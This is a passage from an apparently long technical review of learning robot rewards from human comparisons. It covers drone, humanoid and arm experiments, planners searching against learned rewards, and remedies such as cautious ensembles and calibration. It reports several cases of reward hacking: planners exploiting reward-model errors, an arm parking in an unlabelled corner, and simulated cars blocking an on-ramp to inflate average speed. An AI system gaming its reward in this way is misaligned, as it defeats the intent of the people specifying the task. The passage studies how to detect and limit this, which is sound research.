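where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the clips have predicted rewards of 3 and 2, for which the Bradley–Terry formula gives 0.73. If the networks typically differ by 0.05 per step over 62 steps, the new formula gives 0.96. If they differ by 0.2, it gives 0.67. An unexpected answer therefore costs the model more when its networks agree.

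If the networks became identical, the formula would always predict that the clip with the higher total wins. To prevent this, another term in the loss keeps the average disagreement on labelled clips near 0.05. Because the researchers chose this average, only differences in disagreement between states carry information about uncertainty.

The formula also treats errors at different steps as independent, but a network that overrates a fast roll will probably do so throughout the roll. With a disagreement of 0.05 at each of 62 steps, independent errors give a spread of 0.4 for the whole clip, while perfectly correlated errors would give 3.1. The formula may therefore greatly understate the uncertainty about whole clips.

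The policy's reward is the ensemble's mean plus a random bonus, which is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the networks' disagreement. The bonus averages about 0.8 times the disagreement. If two manoeuvres both have a mean reward of 1, but the networks disagree by 0.1 on the first and by 1 on the second, the policy receives an average of about 1.08 for the first and 1.8 for the second. Training therefore favours the second manoeuvre, which then appears in new clips, and the person's answers show whether it is any good.

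Adding disagreement to the reward is optimistic about uncertainty, which makes sense only while new labels can correct mistakes. Once labelling stops, the bonus would reward the policy for staying where the reward model is least certain. When planning with a frozen reward model, there is more reason to subtract the disagreement than to add it.

The third change keeps the ensemble varied. Before each refit, the program tests the five networks on the newest comparisons, which none of them has trained on, and resets the worst one to random weights. This also stops a single bad network from distorting the measure of how much the networks disagree.

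### How much the changes helped

The table shows true returns for the drone and a simulated two-legged Walker with 1,000 synthetic comparisons. Each figure is the mean of three runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Training method | Drone powerloop | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 | 930.7 ± 12.0 |
| Standard comparison method | 238.9 ± 157.5 | 719.0 ± 9.3 |
| With Gaussian formula | 281.0 ± 187.4 | 777.5 ± 66.2 |
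| With Gaussian formula and bonus | 153.9 ± 174.2 | 829.4 ± 55.5 |
| With all three changes | 382.4 ± 80.8 | 815.1 ± 43.3 |

The full method reached 88.4% of the hand-written reward's score on the drone, compared with 55.2% for the standard method. Their scores differed by 143 points, but with only three runs of each, that difference has a standard error of about 100. Results also varied widely when the drone was trained on the hand-written reward, with a standard deviation of 190.8. Merk and colleagues say the drone often fails to explore beyond an initial half-flip, so whether a run discovers the loop probably explains much of the variation.

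The paper credits the Gaussian formula and the bonus with the largest gains. That fits the Walker results, but on the drone, adding the bonus lowered the score from 281.0 to 153.9. The score rose to 382.4 only after resetting the worst network was added. The drop may have been chance, or a badly fitted network may have created disagreement in useless places and the bonus sent the drone there.

An uncertainty bonus can also lead a robot away from its task. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar bonus on a simulated arm that had to lock a door. The arm did not clearly tend to explore near the lock, because the reward model was uncertain about many irrelevant places as well. *SENIOR* instead gives a bonus for places that appear often in the labelled clips but that the robot has seldom visited recently.

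The scores in the table also come from the point in training where the true reward was highest. If a policy learned to loop and later began to exploit the reward model, its score would not reflect the decline. Someone without a true reward would have to find that point another way.

### A person who disagreed with their own reward

In the human experiment, Merk and colleagues showed one person 1,064 pairs. The person answered "I can't tell" for 64, leaving 1,000 labels, 76 of which were ties. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The same person had designed the hand-written reward, yet their choices matched it on only 561 of the 924 pairs without a tie, or 60.7%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

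Merk and colleagues conclude that the hand-written reward misses what people value in a manoeuvre, such as smoothness and timing. The policy trained on the person's labels learned the powerloop, so the labels must have contained useful information. But we can't tell from the agreement figure alone whether the person's preferences consistently differed from the hand-written reward or their answers were inconsistent. Showing some pairs twice would help, because a person with settled preferences should usually give the same answer again.

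*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often people make mistakes. Five people judged which of two walking robots was closer to a reference video. When the robots were about equally close, people declined to choose around 60% of the time, but when they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time. If drone clips are about as easy to judge, mistakes alone would not explain the 60.7% agreement. Drone clips may be harder, though, because the people judging the walking robots had a reference video and only two features to consider.

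The camera angle may explain part of the disagreement. The hand-written reward heavily penalises leaving the plane of the circle, but a viewer facing the loop can miss a drone's drift towards or away from them. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that judgements depend on the viewpoint and suggest showing several. The false grasp in 2017 also arose from a limited camera view.

A single overall choice also makes the person weigh smoothness against speed and shape. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets people name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and pick a winner for each. One reward model takes the name of a quality as input and scores the robot on it. The policy learns which actions go with which scores, and the user then asks for high scores on every quality. Over four tasks on a real arm and two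 in simulation, this did 38 percentage points better than methods that used one overall choice or only success and failure.

### What the real flight tested

The real drone weighs 220 grams and can produce thrust 6.5 times its weight. Its motors and the air around it differ from the simulator's, and it has little time to recover from an error while upside down, so success in simulation doesn't guarantee success in flight. When Ni and colleagues moved door-opening policies from simulation to a real arm, four methods that had each scored 100% in simulation succeeded in 85%, 40%, 40% and 30% of 20 attempts.

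Flying the real drone was therefore a serious test of the policy. The policy is unlikely to have earned its reward through a movement that only the simulator allowed, because it would probably then have failed in the air. But the flight did not use the reward model, and a policy can also exploit a reward through physically possible movements, as a real arm would if it spun as uselessly as the simulated Reacher did.

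The flights also give little basis for ranking the methods, because policies trained on the hand-written reward, with the standard comparison method, and with the full method on synthetic and human labels all flew continuous powerloops. The evidence is photographs and video, with no count of attempts or crashes.

The person who labelled the clips also chose which saved version of the policy to fly, so a human judged whole policies in addition to making the 1,000 comparisons. This is sensible, since a careful look at the finished behaviour can catch what the reward model missed. It also means the reward model did not have to stay reliable to the end of training, because the person could pick an earlier version if later ones got worse.

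Merk and colleagues then used human comparisons to train a policy to fly a vertical figure-eight, without changing any settings. Nobody had written a reward for this maneuver, so it is better evidence than the powerloop that comparisons can specify a new acrobatic skill. They say the method lets non-experts define such skills, but the powerloop's only annotator was an expert. They leave tests with independent annotators to future work.

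The study does not include a retraining test. It also does not vary optimisation strength, so it is unknown whether true return would keep rising if PPO ran for longer or optimised the learned reward more strongly.

### Humanoids and four-legged robots

*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth et al., 2026) used even fewer human comparisons on a Unitree G1 humanoid. One expert compared 100 pairs of whole attempts, each shown from three viewpoints. GPT-5.5 scored frames from these attempts against a written list of milestones and failures, producing 12 possible sequences of scores for each attempt. The researchers kept the sequences whose totals agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible, then trained a smaller vision-language model to reproduce them.

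The robot's policy was Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, fine-tuned on two hours of demonstrations per task. The robot made 100 attempts at each task, and the reward model scored short pieces of each attempt. A program marked a piece as good if its total reward was in the top 30% of pieces that began from a similar camera view. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on all the pieces and their marks, and prompted it to produce good pieces when they next ran it.

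After two such cycles with a fixed reward model, the real robot's success rate over 100 attempts rose from 93% to 100% for packing a box, from 70% to 98% for inserting a bottle into a carrier, and from 53% to 96% for passing a plate between hands. The robot also learned to retry a failed insertion, which no demonstration had shown.

The 100 comparisons were only a small part of what the reward model learned from. GPT-5.5 already had a good deal of information about objects and hands, and the milestones described each task in words. Because there were 12 sequences to choose from for every attempt, the selection could probably match many of the expert's answers even if those answers were partly arbitrary.

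The optimisation was also mild, because the method favours the better parts of what the robot already does and keeps demonstrations in the training data. This leaves the policy limited room to exploit the reward model's errors. The results also depended heavily on the starting policy. With the same reward model and procedure, another robot model, π0.5, improved from 5% to only 30% on the plate task.

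In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025), a person had to rank only four clips, which amounts to six comparisons. A user asks a small four-legged robot to move playfully, for example, and GPT-4 proposes four ways of walking. The user's ranking then adjusts five numbers for speed, body tilt and type of gait. In a study, five people preferred the result to those of rival methods about 77% of the time. The robot's policy had already learned to walk with any combination of the five numbers, so no policy was trained on the learned reward.

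Some other hardware results, including the door-opening policies of Ni and colleagues, rely on synthetic training labels. For *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) collected 400 comparisons from five volunteers but used them only in simulation. The policies they moved to a real arm had learned from labels generated by a program.

Kadokawa and colleagues also trained on a program's answers, but their method is closer to a retraining test than the drone study's. After every ten comparisons, they refit the reward model and trained a new policy for a four-legged robot from scratch, so a reward that could guide only an already skilled policy would soon fail. Each policy took 12 to 13 minutes to train on one graphics card.

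The method reached the target posture with fewer comparisons than methods that kept training a single policy, and a crawling gait learned this way worked on the real robot. However, the reward was easy to learn because the reward model received only two to six hand-picked features, such as body height and the timing of the feet, while separate constraints kept the robot moving forward at about one metre per second. The learned reward also made up only 40% of each new policy's objective by weight. The other 60% was a bonus for behaviour that was easy to distinguish from that of earlier policies.

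## Planners that search against a reward learned from 300 to 2,000 comparisons

The drone study left open whether a stronger optimiser would have exploited the learned reward. A planner makes this easy to test, because an engineer can change how hard it searches without changing the reward model, robot or task. In November 2026, Bakshi and Bose ran this test on simulated robots, with reward models trained on 300 to 2,000 comparisons. On four of their five main tasks, searching harder for high predicted return lowered true return. The worst case was a drawer-opening arm with a reward learned from 300 human comparisons. With hard search, the arm never opened the drawer in 20 runs, although the policy the planner started from opened it every time.

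### How the planner searches

The planner is model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) lists among three widely adopted planners that work by sampling. In this study it starts from a cloned policy, which has learned to imitate recorded behaviour. At each control step, the planner works out the next 20 actions that the cloned policy would take and makes 256 noisy copies of this plan. It simulates every copy and adds up the reward model's outputs to get a predicted return Ĵ for each one. It then averages the plans, giving plan i the weight

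wᵢ ∝ exp(Ĵᵢ / λ),

executes the first action of the average, and starts again from the next state.

The temperature λ sets how hard the planner searches. If two plans have predicted returns of 3 and 2, the first gets 1.4 times the weight of the second at λ = 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search. At λ = 0.01, their hard search, it gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight, so the planner in effect executes the plan with the highest predicted return. At a very high temperature, all 256 plans get nearly equal weight, and the reward model has almost no influence.

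The cloned policy is a reference policy, which robots trained from random movements lack. Every candidate plan is a noisy version of what the cloned policy would do, so the planner can't immediately switch to an entirely different way of moving. It can still drift far from the cloned policy's behavior over an episode, because it replans at every step from wherever the last action left the robot.

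Planners usually predict the outcome of each plan with a learned model of the robot's movements, which makes its own errors. Bakshi and Bose removed these errors by having the planner predict outcomes with the same simulator in which the robot then moved. They also ran the planner with the true reward. If more search improves results with the true reward but worsens them with the learned one, the reward model's errors must be responsible.

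For HalfCheetah and Hopper, the reward models learned from 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons of 200-step segments. In the other main tasks, a simulated arm opened a drawer, slid a plate or opened a window. The arm's cloned policy imitated ten scripted demonstrations. The labelled clips came from those demonstrations and from 100 attempts by the cloned policy with varying amounts of random noise. A simulated teacher compared pairs of these clips and ordered 86% to 88% of the pairs correctly.

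### What harder search did

The table shows average true returns over 10 or 20 runs. The last column is for hard search with the true reward.

| Task and comparisons | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd-sourced | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd-sourced | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
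| Drawer, 2,000 synthetic | 898 | 899 | 948 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Plate, 2,000 synthetic | 1,111 | 977 | 319 | 1,139 |

HalfCheetah is the clearest example of a learned reward that works better under gentle search than under hard search. Averaging the noisy plans without any reward gave a true return of 233. Gentle search with the learned reward raised that to 480, but hard search lowered it to 262. With the true reward, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980, so the planner did not cause the drop.

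On Hopper, the planner was a large part of the problem. Harder search lowered the return even with the true reward, from 575 to 396, because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead and misses falls that come later. With the learned reward, harder search lowered the return from 468 to 356. This drop is weak evidence of exploitation, because the learned reward did only slightly worse than the true one at hard search, and the difference is within the noise.

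The drawer results depended on the number of comparisons. With 500 synthetic comparisons, hard search left the drawer shut in 9 of 20 runs. With 2,000, it did better than both gentle search and the cloned policy. But on the plate, hard search scored no better with 2,000 comparisons than with 500.

Opening the window was the exception. Hard search raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 at every label budget. Bakshi and Bose trace this to the noise in the plans, which lowered a plan's true return by only 0.33 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.7 to 2.2 on the other tasks. Choosing plans by predicted return more than made up for that loss. Most of the states the robot visited lay outside the labelled data even without search, so poor coverage evidently doesn't always lead to exploitation.

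### The 55 pairs that a person could not tell apart

The human comparisons that led to the worst drawer result were unusually accurate. One author compared 300 pairs of clips, side by side and in random order, and answered "can't tell" for 55. The other 245 answers matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. The resulting reward models had a held-out accuracy of 0.97, the highest in the study. Yet at every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Adding the second author's comparisons, for a total of 500, did not help.

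To find the cause, Bakshi and Bose trained new reward models on the same 300 pairs but took the answers from the true return. Hard search then opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, both with all 300 pairs and after they dropped 55 at random. When they dropped the 55 undecided pairs instead, it never opened the drawer, even though every remaining answer was correct. The reward model was therefore missing the order of the close pairs, and the person's few mistakes can't explain the failure.

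Close pairs probably matter because the planner has to choose among 256 variations on one competent plan. The differences among these are much finer than in an easy pair, which might show one arm pulling the drawer open and another waving at random. In one recorded episode with the human labels, the arm made its pull about 10 cm short of the handle. A person would easily see that this fails, but the reward model may not have learned from the easy comparisons how much those 10 cm matter.

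A "can't tell" option also makes held-out accuracy look better, because it removes the pairs that are hardest to order. The usual advice on ties may not apply to planners. In B-Pref, ties and skipped pairs were sometimes more useful than forced answers, but the policy trained online while new comparisons kept correcting the reward.

Human labels sometimes work better than synthetic ones. On the plate task, hard search with 300 human comparisons had a true return of 1,066, against 499 with synthetic labels on the same pairs. But with 500 human comparisons from both authors, the return fell to 681.

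### Ranking the labelled clips and ranking the plans

Held-out accuracy did not predict which reward models the planner would exploit. The drawer model trained on 500 comparisons passed the held-out accuracy check, even though its correlation with true return across candidate plans was 0.07. The Hopper model would have failed a check on the labelled data, where its output at each step had a correlation of just 0.08 with the true reward, but its predicted returns had a correlation of 0.66 with true return across the planner's candidates.

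The correlation across candidate plans was a much better guide. Bakshi and Bose measured how far the planner's weights had moved from equal weighting using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is 0 when all 256 plans count equally and about 5.5 when one plan has all the weight. With d as its square root, the change in true return from a small amount of search is approximately

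√2 × ρ × σ_J × d,

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true return across the candidates and σ_J is the standard deviation of their true returns. This formula predicted the initial slope to within 6% in eleven of thirteen settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that picking the best of n language model answers changes the true score by αd − βd², where d is the same distance. This curve rises and then falls. Curves of this form also fit the robot results. True return peaked at a distance of about 1.2 for HalfCheetah and 1.0 for Hopper. A distance of 1.2 is about as far as the planner would move by averaging the top 60 of its 256 plans. The curve fell from the start on the plate task and on the drawer with 500 comparisons, and it rose throughout on the window.

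The drawer curve improved slowly with more comparisons. Its initial slope grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons and became positive at around 1,200. A similar pattern appears in language models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the optimiser's KL divergence. On this account, doubling the number of comparisons would justify only a fixed increase in K, because a larger increase risks exploitation of the learned reward and a smaller one forgoes some of the achievable gain.

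The failures took two forms. On the drawer with synthetic labels, the reward model's score for the episode the robot carried out rose sharply as true return fell. The arm lifted its hand into a corner of the workspace that appeared in none of the recordings, and stayed there. On the plate task, and on the drawer with human labels, the score fell along with true return. The planner chose plans with high predicted rewards, but those rewards did not materialise after it had replanned a few times. Bakshi and Bose read this second pattern as the optimiser's curse, in which the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. They present their account of the two patterns as an interpretation and did not prove the mechanisms.

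### Learned dynamics, camera images and best-of-N

No physical robot can plan on a simulator that predicts its movements perfectly, so Bakshi and Bose repeated two tasks with five neural networks that had learned to predict those movements from recordings. With the true reward, hard search still beat the cloned policy, scoring 688 on HalfCheetah and 1,013 on the drawer. With the learned reward, harder search lowered the return from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer, so this drop does not depend on perfect prediction.

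Camera images made the drawer result worse. A reward model that was given 64 × 64 pixel images learned from the same 500 comparisons and had almost the same held-out accuracy, 0.87 against 0.88. Hard search with this model opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs.

Some robots use a simpler search called best-of-N, in which the policy proposes N actions and the robot takes the one with the highest predicted reward. Bakshi and Bose tried this with noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. A single noisy copy gave a true return of 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. Choosing among 16 copies with a reward model trained on 500 synthetic comparisons lowered these returns to 530 and 375. With 2,000 comparisons, best-of-N beat a single noisy copy at every N, even on the plate, where hard MPPI search still failed with that many comparisons.

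Larger robot models can have the same problem. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a case where a mismatched reward model cut a robot policy's simulated success to under a fifth on deliberately difficult instructions. It also warns that best-of-N gains may come from sampling more actions rather than from the reward model's scoring. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that policies trained against video reward models can also go wrong even when aggregate accuracy is good.

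All of Bakshi and Bose's tasks are simulated and their reward models are small networks, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger models or physical robots. Most results average only ten runs (five reward models, each tried from two starting states). The human labels come from two people, both authors, on two arm tasks. A drop from 20 successes in 20 runs to none is too large to attribute to chance, but smaller differences, such as 8 successes in 10 against 6 in 10, could be due to chance.

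### How much a search can lose

A short derivation shows why harder search is riskier even when the reward model stays the same. Let Jᵢ be the true return of plan i and Ĵᵢ its predicted return, in the same units, so that the reward model's error is eᵢ = Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ. Search can be represented by giving each plan a weight, scaled so that the weights average 1. A weight of 1 for every plan means no search, and a plan with a weight of 4 counts four times as much as it would without search.

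The predicted gain from searching is the average of (wᵢ − 1)Ĵᵢ over all the plans, and the true gain is the average of (wᵢ − 1)Jᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives

predicted gain − true gain = average of (wᵢ − 1)eᵢ.

An error that is the same for every plan cancels out, because the terms wᵢ − 1 average zero. Only differences in error between plans matter. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so

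true gain ≥ predicted gain − σₑ × s.

Here σₑ is the error spread, the standard deviation of the error across the candidate plans. The factor s is the root-mean-square of wᵢ − 1, which measures how far the planner's weights are from equal. If the planner averages the top k of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1).

Suppose that predicted returns across 256 plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the error spread is 0.5. The highest-scoring plan has a predicted gain of about 2.8. Its distance is √255, or about 16, so errors could reduce the gain by up to 0.5 × 16 = 8, and the true gain could be as low as −5.2. Averaging the top 64 plans gives a predicted gain of only 1.27, but the distance is √3, or about 1.73, so errors can reduce the gain by at most 0.87. With this milder search, the true gain is at least 0.40.

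The worst case for the single best plan is extreme, because the reward model would have to overrate that plan by 8 and score all the others almost exactly right. If the errors were instead normally distributed and unrelated to true return, the best-scoring plan would bring an average true gain of about 2.1. But the error spread alone can't rule out the worst case, and a planner that replans hundreds of times has many chances to meet a bad one.

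Adding candidates makes the worst case worse. With 1,024 plans, the predicted gain from the best one is about 3.2 instead of 2.8, but errors can reduce it by 16 instead of 8. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) had used a looser version of this bound for language models. It proved that best-of-N eventually gives worse answers as N grows, and proposed a cautious alternative whose answers do not.

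Bakshi and Bose also worked out which weights give the best guarantee for a known error spread σ. They are

wᵢ = max(0, (Ĵᵢ − c) / λ),

where c makes the weights average 1 and the planner adjusts λ until λ × s = σ. Plans that score below c get no weight, and the others count in proportion to how far they exceed it. In the example, c comes out at about 0.24, so roughly 100 of the 256 plans contribute. The predicted gain is 1.40, errors can take away 0.87, and the guarantee is 0.53, somewhat better than the 0.40 from averaging the top 64. If the error spread is as large as the spread of the scores themselves, no weighting can guarantee a gain, and the safest choice is not to search.

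In tests on 2,042 states, this rule never made a worse choice than equal weighting when given the true error spread. Hard search had a higher average gain in ten of thirteen settings, but in its worst states it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of true return.

The guarantee covers only the choice among plans at one state, judged over the next 20 steps. On the plate task, even hard search chose plans that raised true return over those 20 steps, and the loss came later. The robot also executes an average of several plans, which could be worse than any one of them, for example when half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Bakshi and Bose measured the effect of averaging and found it small, at most 0.05 standard deviations on every task except the window task.

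### Cautious ensembles and gentler search

A cautious ensemble scores a plan by the average of several reward models minus a penalty for their disagreement. If five models each give one plan a score of 3 and give another 6, 5, 4, 1 and 1, the second plan has the higher average, 3.4. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers its score to 1.3 and leaves the first plan at 3, so the planner chooses the first.

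*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested two cautious ways to score a language model's answers with an ensemble of reward models. One penalises disagreement within the ensemble, and the other takes its lowest score. Both practically eliminated exploitation when the optimiser picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, even with a quarter of the labels wrong. But the reward models learned from answers to 46,000 prompts, about 90 times the 500 comparisons used for the drawer.

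The robot results were mixed. The table shows true returns at hard search, with successful runs in brackets, for the standard planner and three of the fixes Bakshi and Bose tried. The last row shows the cloned policy for comparison.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic | Drawer, 300 human | Plate, 500 synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
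| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated on 100 ranked pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |
| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |

The cautious ensemble, which penalises disagreement among its five reward models, prevented the failure on the drawer task with synthetic labels but helped little elsewhere. This fits the two forms of failure. The models gave different scores when the arm moved to an unfamiliar corner, so the penalty kept the planner away. The penalty could not stop the planner from exploiting errors that all five models shared, because the models did not disagree there.

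*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proved that a large enough ensemble of reward models removes the effect of unbiased errors, but errors the models share remain however many it contains. *Helping or Herding?* found that language model ensembles are more diverse when their members differ in pretraining, the initial training on general text. Small robot reward models trained from scratch have no pretraining to vary.

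Searching less aggressively is the simpler remedy, but the right temperature depends on the task. A rule that set the temperature automatically did best on HalfCheetah and Hopper, where it beat the cloned policy, but it failed completely on the drawer task with human labels. The weights max(0, (Ĵᵢ − c) / λ) also helped on some tasks at a fixed temperature, mainly because they moved the planner a shorter distance. When they and the standard weights moved the planner equally far, the true return was about the same.

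### Calibrating the search on 100 ranked pairs

The best weights depend on the error spread, which nobody knows on a real task. Ensemble disagreement is a poor substitute because it can be far too small. Bakshi and Bose instead estimate the spread from 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans. Someone ranks each pair, and c is now the share that the reward model orders the same way. If predicted and true returns are jointly normal, the correlation between them is

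ρ̂ = sin(π(c − ½)),

and the error spread is √(1 − ρ̂²) times the standard deviation of the predicted returns. The planner calculates the second factor afresh at every step.

If the reward model orders 83 of the 100 pairs correctly, ρ̂ is 0.86 and the error spread is 0.51, almost the same as in the worked example. If it orders 52 correctly, which is about what a correlation of 0.07 would produce, the error spread is nearly as large as the spread of the scores, and the planner barely searches. At 50 or below, it doesn't search at all. The estimate is rough because, with 100 pairs, the share ordered correctly has a standard error of four or five percentage points.

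Calibration was the safest fix when the ranking came from the true return. With five separate sets of 100 pairs per task, every resulting planner succeeded in all ten of its runs on the drawer and the plate. But much of this safety comes from ignoring the reward model. With the human drawer labels, none of the five planners searched, so their score of 852 is what averaging the noisy plans gives without any reward. On all three arm settings in the table, the cloned policy scored higher than the calibrated planner. The rule was also too cautious on the window task, where harder search would have helped. Calibration can usefully show that a reward model is too poor to search against, but it doesn't improve the model.

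Calibration by people was less reliable. When the author who had labelled the drawer clips also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the reward model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded in all 10. Both people called about 70% of the pairs ties, which left only the easy pairs, so the share that the reward model ordered correctly was misleadingly high. After a statistical correction for the ties, the planner also succeeded in all 10 runs with the labeller's rankings.

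### Labelling the planner's own behaviour

The most effective remedy was to collect comparisons of the planner's own behavior. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer reward model on 250 synthetic comparisons of the original recordings, let the planner search against it, and added 250 comparisons of the resulting episodes. Hard search then had a true return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 comparisons came from the original recordings. Adding a cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, with 10 successes in 10 runs. That is about as good as using 2,000 comparisons of the original recordings, and better than the cloned policy's 898, which none of the fixes in the table beat on the drawer.

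The two measures probably complement each other. New labels correct mistakes the planner has already exploited, and the disagreement penalty discourages it from looking for new ones in unfamiliar states. The experiment covers one task with synthetic labels, but its result agrees with the 2017 finding that comparisons are more useful when people make them during training.

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a simulated system of three masses joined by springs. The procedure started with 20 comparisons. In each round, it ran a planner on the current learned objective, compared the result with that of another controller, and refitted the objective. After 20 rounds, with 40 comparisons in total, the planner did about as well as one trained on 300 randomly chosen comparisons. A rule that stood in for the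 person preferred the planner trained on 40 comparisons from 98 of 200 starting states. The procedure also used true settling times to choose between two fitted objectives in each round. In practice, that choice would require asking a person more questions.

A planner can even seek out uncertain behaviour if labels keep arriving. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the robot's movements and the long-term value of a state. The drone training used a similar bonus, but only for uncertainty about the reward. On ten simulated arm tasks with synthetic labels, success averaged 76.1% over training, compared with 62.6% for a version without the bonus or UBP2's method of choosing pairs. For drawer opening, the figures were 77.7% and 43.7%. Once the label budget runs out, the system stops planning and hands control to a learned policy.

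Bakshi and Bose tested a planner modelled on UBP2, but with a frozen reward model. With the true reward, the planner was the strongest optimiser in their study. With rewards learned from 500 synthetic comparisons, it opened the drawer in 2 of 10 runs and never slid the plate to its target. Performance still collapsed when they removed the bonus for uncertainty, so the collapse seems to have come more from the strength of the search than from the bonus.

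## Reward models that start from other tasks, hand-written rewards or robot video

In the drawer experiments, the planner relied only on the comparisons. When none of them showed the planner's own behaviour, hard search needed about 2,000 comparisons to beat the policy it started from. Other researchers start the reward model from earlier tasks, an existing hand-written reward, or a large collection of robot videos.

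### Pretraining on earlier tasks

A reward model that has already learned to judge how a robot handles windows and drawers should need fewer comparisons to learn to judge how it handles a door. To test this, Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrained reward models on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 25 variations that placed objects differently. A program answered 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total, before the new task began.

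Fitting one network to all of these comparisons at once could fail. Suppose each earlier task rewards the hand for being near a different spot. The network would learn a blurred average of the spots, which is little help with a new one. Hejna and Sadigh instead used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights ψ that become good after a small training step on any single task. It minimises

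Σᵢ Lᵢ(ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ)),

where Lᵢ is the cross-entropy loss on task i's comparisons and α is the size of the step. In the example, good starting weights would encode that being closer to some spot is better, and a few new comparisons would then determine where the spot is.

Training on a new task works much as it does in PEBBLE, except that the program resets the reward model to its pretrained weights after each batch of answers. It then adapts the model again to all the new task's comparisons so far. Continuing to adapt the previous version worked less well.

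Hejna and Sadigh used a twentieth as many comparisons as PEBBLE to train policies that succeeded nearly every time on almost all of six new tasks. The number of synthetic comparisons ranged from 200 for closing a window to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole, with 1,000 for opening a drawer. PEBBLE could not learn the tasks from so few comparisons.

The tests with human labels used between 36 and 100 comparisons per task. One person, who already knew the method and the tasks, taught the robot arm to close a window with 64 comparisons in about 45 minutes, including training time. People often could not see a difference within the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most, so the researchers let them skip pairs and chose half of the pairs at random in the arm tasks.

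Learning from few comparisons also requires accurate answers. When four people each gave 48 answers to teach a simulated arm to reach a hidden target, performance began to decline once their answers matched the true reward less than 75% of the time. The crowd-sourced HalfCheetah labels that Bakshi and Bose used matched the true reward 73% of the time.

Pretraining can also lead a reward model to reward behavior that a new task doesn't need. An arm can close a door by slamming into it, and PEBBLE made some progress that way. The pretrained reward instead encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, as earlier tasks had required. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better on a task very unlike the earlier ones.

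They also trained policies in simulation on synthetic labels and ran them on a real Franka arm. The arm stopped an average of 5.6 and 6.1 cm from two reaching targets, compared with 12.9 and 10.5 cm for PEBBLE. In a pushing task, the block ended up an average of 5.6 and 18.8 cm from its two targets, also closer than with PEBBLE. But all four averages fall outside the researchers' own limits for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing. The move from simulation to a real arm may account for part of the error.

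*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adapts the policy instead of the reward model. Its method chooses a sequence of questions that should reveal the most about the new task even if some answers are wrong.

### Correcting a hand-written reward

A programmer can often write a reward that is mostly correct. In the traffic simulation that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, the hand-written reward is the average speed of all vehicles, while the true reward depends on people's journey times. A policy trained on average speed makes the self-driving cars block the on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic fast because no other vehicles can join it.

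Their method, preference-based reward repair, keeps the hand-written reward and learns only what to add to it:

corrected reward = hand-written reward + g(state, action, next state),

where g is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current corrected reward and compares its episodes with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few recordings of human driving. If the reward has a loophole, the trained policy will probably use it and the reference policy probably won't. The comparisons therefore target the loophole. Comparing the trained policy's episodes only with each other might show merely that one blocked ramp is slightly better than another.

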